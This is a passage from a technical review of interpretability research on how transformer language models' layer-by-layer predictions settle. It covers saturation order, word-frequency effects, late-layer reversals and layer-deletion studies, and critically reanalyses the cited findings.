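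$$\cos(h_\ell, h_L) = \frac{\ell c^2}{c\sqrt{\ell}\; c\sqrt{L}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{L}}.$$

The hidden state can grow steadily more similar to the final state even if each layer's update points in a random direction. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost at right angles to one another. If the state in a six-layer model is the sum of such updates, one per layer and all the same length, its cosine similarity to the final state is about 0.41, 0.58, 0.71, 0.82, 0.91 and 1 after successive layers. A smooth rise in similarity is therefore not evidence of a learned strategy.

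If the updates differ in length, the formula becomes

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_L) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k \le \ell} \|u_k\|^2}{\sum_{k \le L} \|u_k\|^2}}.$$

In a ten-layer model whose last update is three times as long as each of the others, the similarity is only 0.71 after layer 9. Convergence then looks late because one update is large.

Real models only partly meet the assumptions. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in OPT models the cosine similarity between the stream and the next update is close to zero, as the baseline requires, but the baseline also requires each update to be at right angles to every earlier update, not just to their sum. The assumption that updates have equal lengths fails more clearly. In *Deja Vu* the first layer's update is large relative to the stream, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds much larger contributions from the first few and the final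 layers than from the middle layers. With such updates, the baseline curve rises steeply at both ends and is flatter in the middle.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It compares the measured similarity between layers with a reference value that accounts for updates accumulating in the residual stream, and counts only the excess as additional redundancy.

The baseline explains why intermediate states approach the model's *own* final state, but not why they become better at predicting real text. Random updates would not improve those predictions on average. The perplexity curves and gradient measurements from Belrose and colleagues are therefore better evidence of learned refinement than a falling divergence from the model's final output.

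### Testing the order of the top five tokens

The claim about ranks comes from *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024), which extends the saturation event from the top token to lower places in the ranking. The $k$-th saturation layer is the first layer from which the token in place $k$ stays the same up to the output, and it must come before the last layer. In the paper's illustration from the 48-layer GPT2-XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

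The researchers used the logit lens on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles. They kept only positions where the first place had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers, which left enough layers to study the other places. This filter would exclude their own illustration. They then ranked the saturation layers of the top five places at each position. The average rank rose from each place to the next, and every difference was statistically significant.

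They repeated the analysis on two other kinds of transformer. ViT-L/16, an image classifier with 24 layers, showed the same order when tested on 5,000 images. In the 32-layer decoder of Whisper-large, a speech recogniser tested on 5,000 recordings, the order held only up to the third place. They also tested GPT2-XL with random weights. Its predictions were meaningless, but its top places still tended to settle in order, up to the fourth.

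To measure the strength of the order, the researchers used a strict version of Kendall's $\tau$. For each pair of places, it checks whether the higher-ranked place settled in an earlier layer:

$$\tau_{\text{strict}} = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the expected order and $D$ is the number of all other pairs, including ties. The average share of pairs in order is then $(1+\tau_{\text{strict}})/2$.

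| Model | Average strict $\tau$ | Pairs in order | Positions with positive $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 0.187 | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 0.082 | 54.1% | 49.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.149 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Whisper-large | 0.210 | 60.5% | 63.8% |

The order is a tendency with many exceptions. In trained GPT2-XL, about four pairs in ten are tied or reversed, and with tens of thousands of tokens even a weak tendency becomes statistically significant. But because the measure counts ties as failures, $\tau$ would be below zero if there were no order at all, so a value of 0.187 is further from chance than its distance from zero suggests. The number of places compared also varies between positions, which makes the coefficients hard to compare between models.

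Lioubashevski and colleagues checked the coefficients by shuffling the saturation layers within each position. None of 1,000 shuffles of the GPT2-XL data produced an average as high as the real one. This rules out chance, but not an effect of the filter. Suppose each place in a 48-layer model settles at a random layer from 1 to 47, independently of the others. If a researcher keeps only positions where first place settles by layer 40, first place settles before second in about 56 per cent of them and after it in 41 per cent. A researcher relying on the shuffle test would mistake that difference for real order. The filter cannot explain an order among the second to fifth places, because it applies only to the first.

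### A switch between tasks or a by-product of ranking

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks. Task 1 is to choose the top token, task 2 is to choose the second token, and so on. When the model finishes one task, a signal in the residual stream switches the later layers to the next. They support this proposal with two experiments and contrast it with the view that each layer refines the prediction slightly.

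In the first experiment they trained a simple linear classifier to tell from a layer's state which task the model was on. They included every layer equally often in each class, so that the classifier could not succeed just by recognising the layer. Its accuracy was 91.4 per cent on GPT2-XL and 63.8 per cent on the image model, where guessing would give 20 per cent, and 52.7 per cent on Whisper, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

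On *untrained* GPT2-XL, the classifier reached 86.1 per cent accuracy with three classes, against 33.3 per cent by guessing. The researchers conclude that the architecture alone encodes the task. But a network with random weights has not learned a procedure for choosing tokens one by one, so the high accuracy suggests that the classifier detects some general property of states whose top ranks have stopped changing, such as the length of the vector.

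The other experiment was an intervention on pairs of positions in the same text that had the same final top token but saturation layers at least ten apart. In one pair, the token "artist" settled at layer 25 for one position and layer 40 for the other. The researchers copied the early-settling position's state into the next layer of the other position's run and checked whether the token now settled there. Across 200 pairs, it often did when the copied state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never when the state came from an earlier layer. The image and speech models gave similar results.

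A switch would produce this sudden change, but most of the contrast can be explained without a separate signal, because the researchers replaced the whole state. A state from after saturation already ranks "artist" first, with enough of a lead to keep it there through the remaining layers of its own run, and copying the state copies that lead. A state from two or more layers before saturation would not have settled at the next layer in its own run either. A stricter test would copy only the direction that the classifier uses and leave the logits unchanged.

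A token's rank can also change suddenly without a sudden change in the model. If one token's logit rises from 2.0 to 2.2 in a single layer while another's stays at 2.1, the two tokens swap order even though the residual stream has hardly changed.

The additive baseline offers a simpler explanation of the order, partly because of the way ranks work. When two neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap, both places change at once. Let $s_k$ be the last layer at which places $k$ and $k+1$ swap. If the ranking changes only through such swaps, then

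$$\ell^1 = s_1, \qquad \ell^2 = \max(s_1, s_2), \qquad \ell^3 = \max(s_2, s_3),$$

where $\ell^k$ is the saturation layer of place $k$. First place can settle before second place or at the same layer, but never after it. Real layers can make larger changes. If one layer drops the leader below second place and lifts a token from below to the top, second place can keep the same token and so settle earlier than first. Still, the definition itself favours the reported order for the top two places.

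For lower places, the order depends on how far apart the logits are. In the baseline, each logit is a sum of many small random contributions, so the final logits roughly follow a bell curve. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the expected gap is about 0.23 standard deviations between the first and second logits, 0.12 between the second and third, and 0.08 between the third and fourth. Later layers can reverse smaller gaps more easily, so swaps lower in the ranking tend to continue longer. The top places therefore settle roughly in order without any task or switch.

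This fits the result in the untrained model, which a learned procedure cannot explain. The order is stronger in trained GPT2-XL, so training adds something. It may add a sequence of tasks, or the trained model may often give its first choice a large lead, which makes later changes to first place less likely. One could separate these explanations by simulating random updates with the same sizes and final gaps as in the trained model and comparing the strength of the order. Lioubashevski and colleagues did not include such a simulation in their controls.

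In the baseline, a 48-layer model with equal random updates, a single layer changes the difference between two logits by about 0.20 standard deviations, nearly as much as the top token's expected lead. The top token would therefore often change in the last few layers. The baseline doesn't explain positions where the top token settles much earlier, and the obvious candidate explanation is a large learned lead.

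When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second choice was also more likely to be correct if it had settled early. It was correct 32.0 per cent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17.1 per cent if it changed in the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers do useful work on the second choice. However, the comparison does not control for how predictable the text was, and second choices might both settle earlier and be correct more often where the text is easier to predict.

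### Later evidence

In the version of their paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Lioubashevski and colleagues still claim that the order appears even in untrained transformers. No one seems to have independently tested the rank order in a recent language model since then. Hu measured saturation events in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and proposes that the distribution narrows first, then the top token settles, then the lower-ranked tokens settle. But Hu measured only the first two steps and took the last from Lioubashevski and colleagues.

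In Hu's measurements, the share of tokens whose top prediction settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model without further training after pretraining. It also tended to repeat itself under Hu's settings, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones. Its earlier settling may therefore partly reflect how repetitive its text was.

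Late settling would make the original experiment hard to repeat on such models. In gpt-oss-20B, which has 24 layers, the median token settles at layer 21. The filter that Lioubashevski and colleagues applied to GPT2-XL would keep only the gpt-oss-20B tokens that settle by layer 20, so it would discard at least half of the data.

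## Which predictions settle early and which settle late

A model's predictions settle at different depths, even within one sentence. Researchers have looked for what the early predictions have in common, and the simplest candidate is the token's frequency in ordinary text.

### Frequent tokens in the first layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave each model English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token after every layer. They also ranked each model's vocabulary by frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and tokens outside the top thousand make up 35 to 40 per cent.

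In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after layer 1 was one of the ten most frequent tokens at more than 75 per cent of positions. By the last layer, this had fallen to 33 per cent. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were the top prediction at about 10 per cent of positions in the early layers, and that share roughly quadrupled by the output. The other three models showed a similar trend.

Later layers replace most of these early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, when the top guess after layer 1 was one of the ten most frequent tokens, later layers replaced it almost 80 per cent of the time. They replaced guesses from outside the thousand most frequent tokens nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the overall share of early guesses replaced, with more than 80 per cent in one place and about 60 to 80 per cent in another.

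The figures for Pythia-6.9B also show that layer 1 settles few predictions. If one of the ten most common tokens leads after layer 1 at 75 per cent of positions, and a fifth of those guesses survive, then these guesses match the final prediction at about 15 per cent of positions. The final prediction is one of these ten tokens at 33 per cent of positions, so even when the model ends up predicting a very common token, that token led after layer 1 less than half the time.

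Gupta and colleagues call the pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, the first layers have little information from the text, so the model's top prediction is a token that is common in text generally. Later layers use more of the context and replace that prediction with a more specific one.

### A guess by the model or by the lens

The tuned lens could produce this pattern even if the first layers contained no guess at all. Its training minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$. Suppose the stream at some layer gave the lens no information about the text. The lens could then do no better than return one distribution $q$ at every position, and the best choice would be the average of the final distributions:

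$$\arg\min_q \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \bar p.$$

If the model's final distribution at each of four positions gives "the" 30 per cent and a different noun 70 per cent, the average of the four distributions gives "the" 30 per cent and each noun 17.5 per cent. A lens that returned this average would rank "the" first at all four positions, although the model never ranks it first at the output.

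Gupta and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by comparing each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average probability at the output of Pythia-6.9B. The averages matched, so the team concluded that the lens does not put extra probability on frequent tokens. But the averages also match in the example above, where "the" has 30 per cent in both, even though the top-ranked token is misleading. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the guess comes from the model or from the lens.

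They also retrained the lens after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. How strong this evidence is depends on how they made the reduction. If they scaled down the term for "the" in every comparison between distributions, a lens without information would have learned to give "the" about a thousandth of its usual weight, so the result would count heavily against the lens explanation. If they only skipped positions where the model predicted "the", the lens could still have learned a high average for "the" from the remaining positions. In either case, the test changed the training for only one of the ten most common tokens.

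They also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, not only the early ones, because each layer's lens has the same training objective. This does not follow, because a lens falls back on the average only where it can extract little from the stream, which is most likely near the input.

The plain logit lens does not show this pattern, because tokens from outside the top thousand dominate its early-layer predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in early layers and to the size of that group, tens of thousands of tokens. They are probably right, but the evidence for early frequent-token guesses then comes from the tuned lens alone. In early layers, that lens's advantage may come mostly from its fixed vector, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

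Some of the early signal must still come from the model. "The" was only the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, so the lens gave different tokens at different positions, which requires information from the stream. That information may be little more than the identity of the current token. Removing the fixed vector and recounting the top tokens would show how much of the preference for common tokens remains.

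### Rare words in a copying task

The effect of word frequency is hard to isolate in natural text, because common words also tend to be short, grammatical and easy to predict. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. Induction heads solve this kind of task, which doesn't depend on what the words mean.

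Each prompt contained words from only one of four frequency bands. Within each band, the most frequent word was about 3.5 times as common as the least frequent. The researchers used only lowercase whole words, matched the bands for word length, and left out the extremes of the frequency range. They tested five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

With the logit lens, predictions of low-frequency words converged later than predictions of high-frequency words in all five models, at relative depths of 0.78 to 0.90 compared with 0.61 to 0.72. The gap was about 0.06 of the model's depth in the 6-layer Pythia-70M (roughly 0.4 layers) and about 0.29 in the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B (roughly 7 layers).

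Task accuracy does not explain the gap. The four larger models answered at least 92.9 per cent of prompts correctly in every band. Only Pythia-70M's accuracy depended strongly on frequency. It rose from 30.1 per cent for the rarest band to 67.0 per cent for the most common, and that model had a gap of less than one layer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the measurement with the tuned lens, and rare words still converged later in all five models. The two lenses tend to have opposite biases. The logit lens gives frequent tokens too little probability in the early layers, as Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, while a tuned lens with little information ranks them too high. A bias in one lens is therefore unlikely to explain why rare words converge later with both. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gap in Pythia-1.4B was about five times the gap in Pythia-70M with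 the logit lens but only about three times with the tuned lens.

The evidence is against the natural explanation that rare words use a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position of one prompt into the run of another prompt, whose words came from a different frequency band. At the layer where this worked best, every model except the smallest then gave the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. Copying between prompts from the same band had the same success rate to within 0.4 percentage points, so the states are interchangeable between rare and common words.

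Two predictions can rely on the same mechanism and still settle several layers apart. An induction head only raises the copied token's logit, and the token may need further contributions before it ranks first. A rare token may also start with a lower logit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that late MLPs contribute slightly more for rare words, but differences in the components used and in the length of the embeddings did not explain why rare words settle later, and they leave the cause open.

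### Grammatical words and recalled facts

Gupta and colleagues also grouped final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each model and word class, and recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Prepositions and punctuation were also early. The order was similar for the last layer at which the token rose to first place, so it does not depend on tokens that ranked first only briefly in early layers.

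The frequency effect may also explain part of this difference. A lens that returned "the" at every position would appear to find the answer at layer 1 whenever the final prediction was "the". Gupta and colleagues make the same connection, though they attribute the early guess to the model rather than to the lens. Separating grammar from frequency would require comparing function words with equally common content words, which their analysis does not do.

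Direct measurements of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, give some support for the order. Chen and colleagues plotted the divergence from the final layer for each token of one answer. Words such as "and" and "is" converged in fairly shallow layers, while the tokens after "+" and "=" settled only in deep ones. The answer, "13", settled late when it first appeared and in gradually earlier layers when repeated. Since the token was the same each time, its general frequency cannot explain the change.

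Factual answers of more than one token show the same dependence on context. Gupta and colleagues used questions from the MQuAKE dataset, such as where the Statue of Liberty is, and analysed the answers the models got right. In three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B's final choice first ranked top at about layer 27 on average for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is much easier to predict. The three averages do not cover exactly the same facts, because the number of prompts ranged from 409 for the first token to 924 for the third.

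Single-token answers became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model must prepare the rest of a long answer before it can produce the first token. In their analysis of wrong answers, however, the first token of a long answer took no more layers than a single-token answer. Later tokens still tended to need fewer layers than the first, so the benefit of having the start of the answer in the text is the better-supported finding.

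Facts settle later than function words, but not necessarily later than other content words. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token facts became the top prediction several layers earlier than the average noun or verb.

### Harder problems

The kind of answer can also settle before the answer itself. Gupta and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, with four solved examples before each one. In roughly the first half of the layers, the letters A, B, C and D rose to the top ranks, and the remaining layers reordered them.

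They confirmed this without a lens. They took the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer during an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. The switch happened at the layer indicated by the tuned lens in three of the four models. The exception was Llama3-8B, partly because the lens kept "neutral" in the top ranks even though it was not an option.

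*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tests whether harder problems of the same kind need more layers. Each problem is a short family story that ends with an unfinished sentence about how two people are related, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the answer is "grandson". Every answer is a single token. Difficulty is the number of relationships the model must combine, from 2 to 10, with 100 stories at each level. The researchers used the logit lens on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

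In every model, family words had high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in predicting the correct word began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for all stories. The smaller models also solved the task poorly, so they may not have been doing the computation that would need extra layers.

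These curves measure the depth at which the *correct* answer becomes readable, which can differ from the depth at which the model settles on a prediction. For example, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct answer first for up to half of the hardest stories at intermediate layers, but for only about 10 per cent at the output.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using two methods. LoRA trains small additions to selected weight matrices, here those of the attention heads, and leaves the original weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes every weight. Both methods taught the models the task. After LoRA, the logit lens showed the answers to easy and hard stories emerging at similar layers, but after full fine-tuning, answers to harder stories emerged later, especially in larger models. The fully fine-tuned models had also lost their general ability to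 model language, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training, which the LoRA models could solve.

Interventions showed that the LoRA models used more layers for longer, harder stories, even though the logit lens showed no delay in when the answer became readable. The researchers changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original state at a single layer and position to see where the information about that relationship was at that layer. In the models from both kinds of fine-tuning, when stories were longer, information began to move between positions at earlier layers and finished arriving at the last position at later layers.

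Earlier studies had found no such effect of difficulty. According to the paper on family stories, Csordás, Manning and Potts saw no evidence that models combine intermediate results in later layers when a question has several steps, and Yi Hu, Cai Zhou and Muhan Zhang saw no systematic relation between difficulty and relative depth. Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The MQuAKE results show how such an average can hide a delay in the token where the model does most of the reasoning, since the first token of an answer can settle at layer 27 and the third at layer 12.

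### Late-settling tokens in reasoning text

Chen and colleagues use settling depth to compare whole answers. They call a token "deep-thinking" if its prediction first comes close to the final one in about the last 15 per cent of the layers, and they measure the share of such tokens in an answer.

They tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics and one set of graduate-level science. They sampled 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers into five groups by their share of late-settling tokens, and correlated this share with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model setting and question set, and was negative in only two. The number of tokens in an answer had an average correlation of −0.594 with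 accuracy, so longer answers tended to be wrong more often.

Each of these correlations is calculated from five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 12 of the 32 do. Most of the 32 are positive, which is better evidence than any one value. But the result also depends on the measure of divergence. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence is unstable when early distributions are nearly flat.

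When Chen and colleagues set GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning level, its accuracy rose but its share of late-settling tokens fell, so the share does not simply measure how much a model reasons. They suggest that at the higher level the model spreads its work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision. They warn against comparing the share between models or reasoning levels.

The kind of text may affect the share of late-settling tokens as much as effort does. Numbers and the results of calculations tend to settle late, while connecting words tend to settle early, so an answer that reaches the calculation quickly has a higher share than a wordier one. On one AIME question, a correct answer of 3,725 tokens had a share of 19.0 per cent, and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens had 13.9 per cent. Comparing only tokens of one type, such as numbers, would help to separate the effect of effort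 from that of wording.

Another result raises doubts about the effort interpretation. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest shares and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, this gave 94.7 per cent accuracy when they measured the share on only the first 50 tokens, and 94.0 per cent when they measured it on the whole answer. The first 50 tokens come before nearly all of the reasoning, so the share measured there more likely reflects how an answer begins than the effort that goes into solving the problem.

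### How far the patterns extend

The finding that rare words settle later is the best supported of these findings, because it appears with both lenses and at every model size tested. However, all five models belong to one family and share the same training data. Function words settle early in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, but the evidence comes mainly from the tuned lens and does not control for word frequency. No general rule links a prediction's difficulty to the depth at which it settles. The effect of difficulty differs between pretrained models, changes with the fine-tuning method, and can appear in interventions when the logit lens shows no effect.

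With the same weights, a prediction can settle several layers earlier or later depending on the input. In Pythia-1.4B, changing only the frequency of the words shifts the settling layer by about seven. A comparison of settling depths between two training runs must therefore use the same positions in the same texts. It should also include only positions where both runs predict the same token, since otherwise one run's prediction may settle later simply because its token is rarer.

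## Predictions that later layers reverse, and what layers do after settling

A prediction can settle late because it takes many layers to form, or because late layers overturn an answer that earlier layers already favoured. Such reversals are the main evidence against the idea that models approach the right answer steadily. In Phi-4-Reasoning, on the hardest family stories, the correct word was the top prediction far more often at intermediate layers than at the output. Divergence from the model's own output can still fall steadily during a reversal, because that output can be wrong.

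### Letter counts that do not reach the output

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a number. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts, divided equally among the correct answers 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

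The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the residual stream. Each probe predicted how often one letter occurs in a word and was tested on words it had not been trained on. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80 per cent at most layers in every model, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information does not reach that position.

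With the logit lens, they followed the gap between the probability of the answer the model gave and the probability of the correct one,

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{given}) - P(\text{correct}),$$

on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP produced nearly the whole effect, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit and conclude that they suppress a correct answer the model has already computed. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

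A widening gap between the wrong and correct answers does not show that the last layer suppresses the correct one, because the gap can grow while the correct answer gains probability. Suppose the lens gives numbers almost no probability until the last layer, which then gives 50 per cent to "1" and 20 per cent to the correct "2". The gap grows by 30 points, although nothing has suppressed "2". Choosing only prompts that the model answers wrongly also guarantees that the gap ends above zero. The correct answer may have gained probability in the paper's own results. The paper reports that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 per cent. If that means percentage points, and the gap grew by only 17, the correct answer must have gained about 13.

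The probe results are also open to doubt. Each probe handles a single letter, so it may be reading the word's spelling from the residual stream, and the model could encode the spelling without counting that letter.

The causal evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers ran a prompt, saved its internal states, copied them one at a time into a run with a different word or letter, and measured how much of the original preference for the correct count returned. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which they place in the final layer, reduced that preference by 10 to 15 per cent, as expected of a suppressing component. But they acknowledge that patching isolates suppression less precisely than the lens does, and they do not report removing the late MLPs to see whether the models then count correctly. The study shows that these models fail to use information they contain, but its evidence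 that late layers reverse a finished answer is weaker.

### Misleading examples

An earlier experiment with a stronger intervention supports late reversal. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, then a new item to classify. In some prompts they switched the labels consistently, for instance by labelling every positive review negative. They tested 14 datasets and used the logit lens to read the models' answers at each layer.

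In early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and switched labels. After a certain layer, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with switched ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With switched labels, stopping after layer 16 gave better accuracy than running the whole model on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this *overthinking*.

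They also removed parts of the later layers to find out what caused the decline. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, with switched labels:

| Model | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late heads removed | Only late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late MLPs had little effect. In GPT-NeoX, no removal changed accuracy by more than the standard error of about 1.5 points, so the evidence that late heads lower accuracy comes mostly from GPT-J.

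The responsible heads resemble induction heads. They attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and raise the probability of those labels. Halawi and colleagues picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly on a toy dataset and set their outputs to zero. This closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between correct and switched labels across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. The heads sit mainly after the layer where the curves separate, which is consistent with their reversing the prediction.

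By reversing the prediction, the late layers may make the classification worse but predict the text better. When every previous label in a text is switched, another switched label is a sensible prediction of what comes next. In a control experiment that supports this reading, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", and the intermediate layers no longer did better than chance. Their earlier success must have depended on what the label words mean, whereas the later heads copy the pattern in the prompt.

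The accuracy measure also differs from a settling criterion. For two classes, it counts an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset, even if another token has the highest probability. The experiment therefore shows that the preference between labels reverses, but not that the top token had settled and then changed.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and saw overthinking in more models, including BLOOM-560M, as Halawi and colleagues note. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports overthinking on every task tested and uses it to guard against harmful context. On most of its datasets, and for a wide range of stopping thresholds, a model that could stop at an intermediate layer handled harmful context better than the full model.

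### Deleting and swapping layers

If the top token has already settled, the remaining layers might seem dispensable. One way to find out is to delete a layer, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged. Another is to swap two neighbouring layers. If $f$ and $g$ are the updates that two successive layers compute from their input, the normal and swapped results are

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + g(h) + f\big(h + g(h)\big).$$

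Swapping two layers leaves their combined output unchanged if neither layer's update depends on what the other adds. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the layers work largely independently.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each layer with its neighbour, using a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact. In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions. Belrose and colleagues had already found that deleting any layer but the first barely raised perplexity.

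This robustness is poor evidence that a prediction has settled, because models are also robust to deletions in middle layers where the logit lens shows little progress towards the output.

It also does not show that the order of layers is unimportant for a particular circuit. Swapping layers 5 and 6 would break an induction circuit whose two heads are in those layers, but not one with heads in layers 3 and 9. The damage would also look smaller when averaged over ordinary text, because only some tokens need the circuit.

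### Four stages or two halves

Lad and colleagues propose that a language model's layers fall into four stages. In *detokenization*, the earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. These layers attend disproportionately to the previous five tokens, and one head in the second layer of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last fragment. In *feature engineering*, the model builds information about meaning and context that later layers can use, but the logit lens shows little progress towards predicting the next token.

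*Prediction ensembling* begins around the middle of the network, where the researchers found growing numbers of "prediction neurons", MLP units that raise the logits of particular tokens. These neurons are most common about 85 per cent of the way through the network. The researchers compared them to voters, none of whom is essential. To test this comparison, they trained classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token was "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself.

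In the last stage, *residual sharpening*, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. Despite the stage's name, the intermediate predictions of some Pythia models became less certain in the final layers, which suggests that these layers also correct overconfidence. Late suppression may therefore be a normal part of making a prediction, so finding it in a letter-counting task does not by itself indicate a fault.

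Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are blurred, and the averages may not describe every kind of token. The evidence for a distinct second stage also depends on the logit lens, which can miss progress in early layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) instead describe two halves of the network in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, and checked the results on other Llama and Qwen models. Around the middle of the network, each layer's update became much smaller relative to the stream. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as updates accumulate, but this drop was abrupt. At the same depth, the updates changed from mostly opposing the stream's existing contents to mostly reinforcing them.

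They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, although the prediction for the current token depended on second-half layers about as much as on earlier ones. They also skipped layers at earlier positions only and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping second-half layers this way had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half thus seems to adjust the current prediction without producing intermediate results that other layers or later tokens need.

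This agrees with much of the four-stage account. An ensemble of voters would make independent adjustments to a prediction, and both studies find a change near the middle. But Csordás and colleagues question part of the evidence for the early stages. A decline with depth in attention to the previous five tokens could mean that the model has finished combining nearby tokens, or only that it is attending to a wider range of text.

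The larger disagreement is about what extra layers are for. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of a 14-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. This is compatible with each stage occupying a fixed share of the network, but not with deeper models adding new stages. However, a linear map can miss new computations that make up only a small part of the residual stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, and confirms that models underuse their later layers across sizes, training methods and tasks.

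### Stopping early

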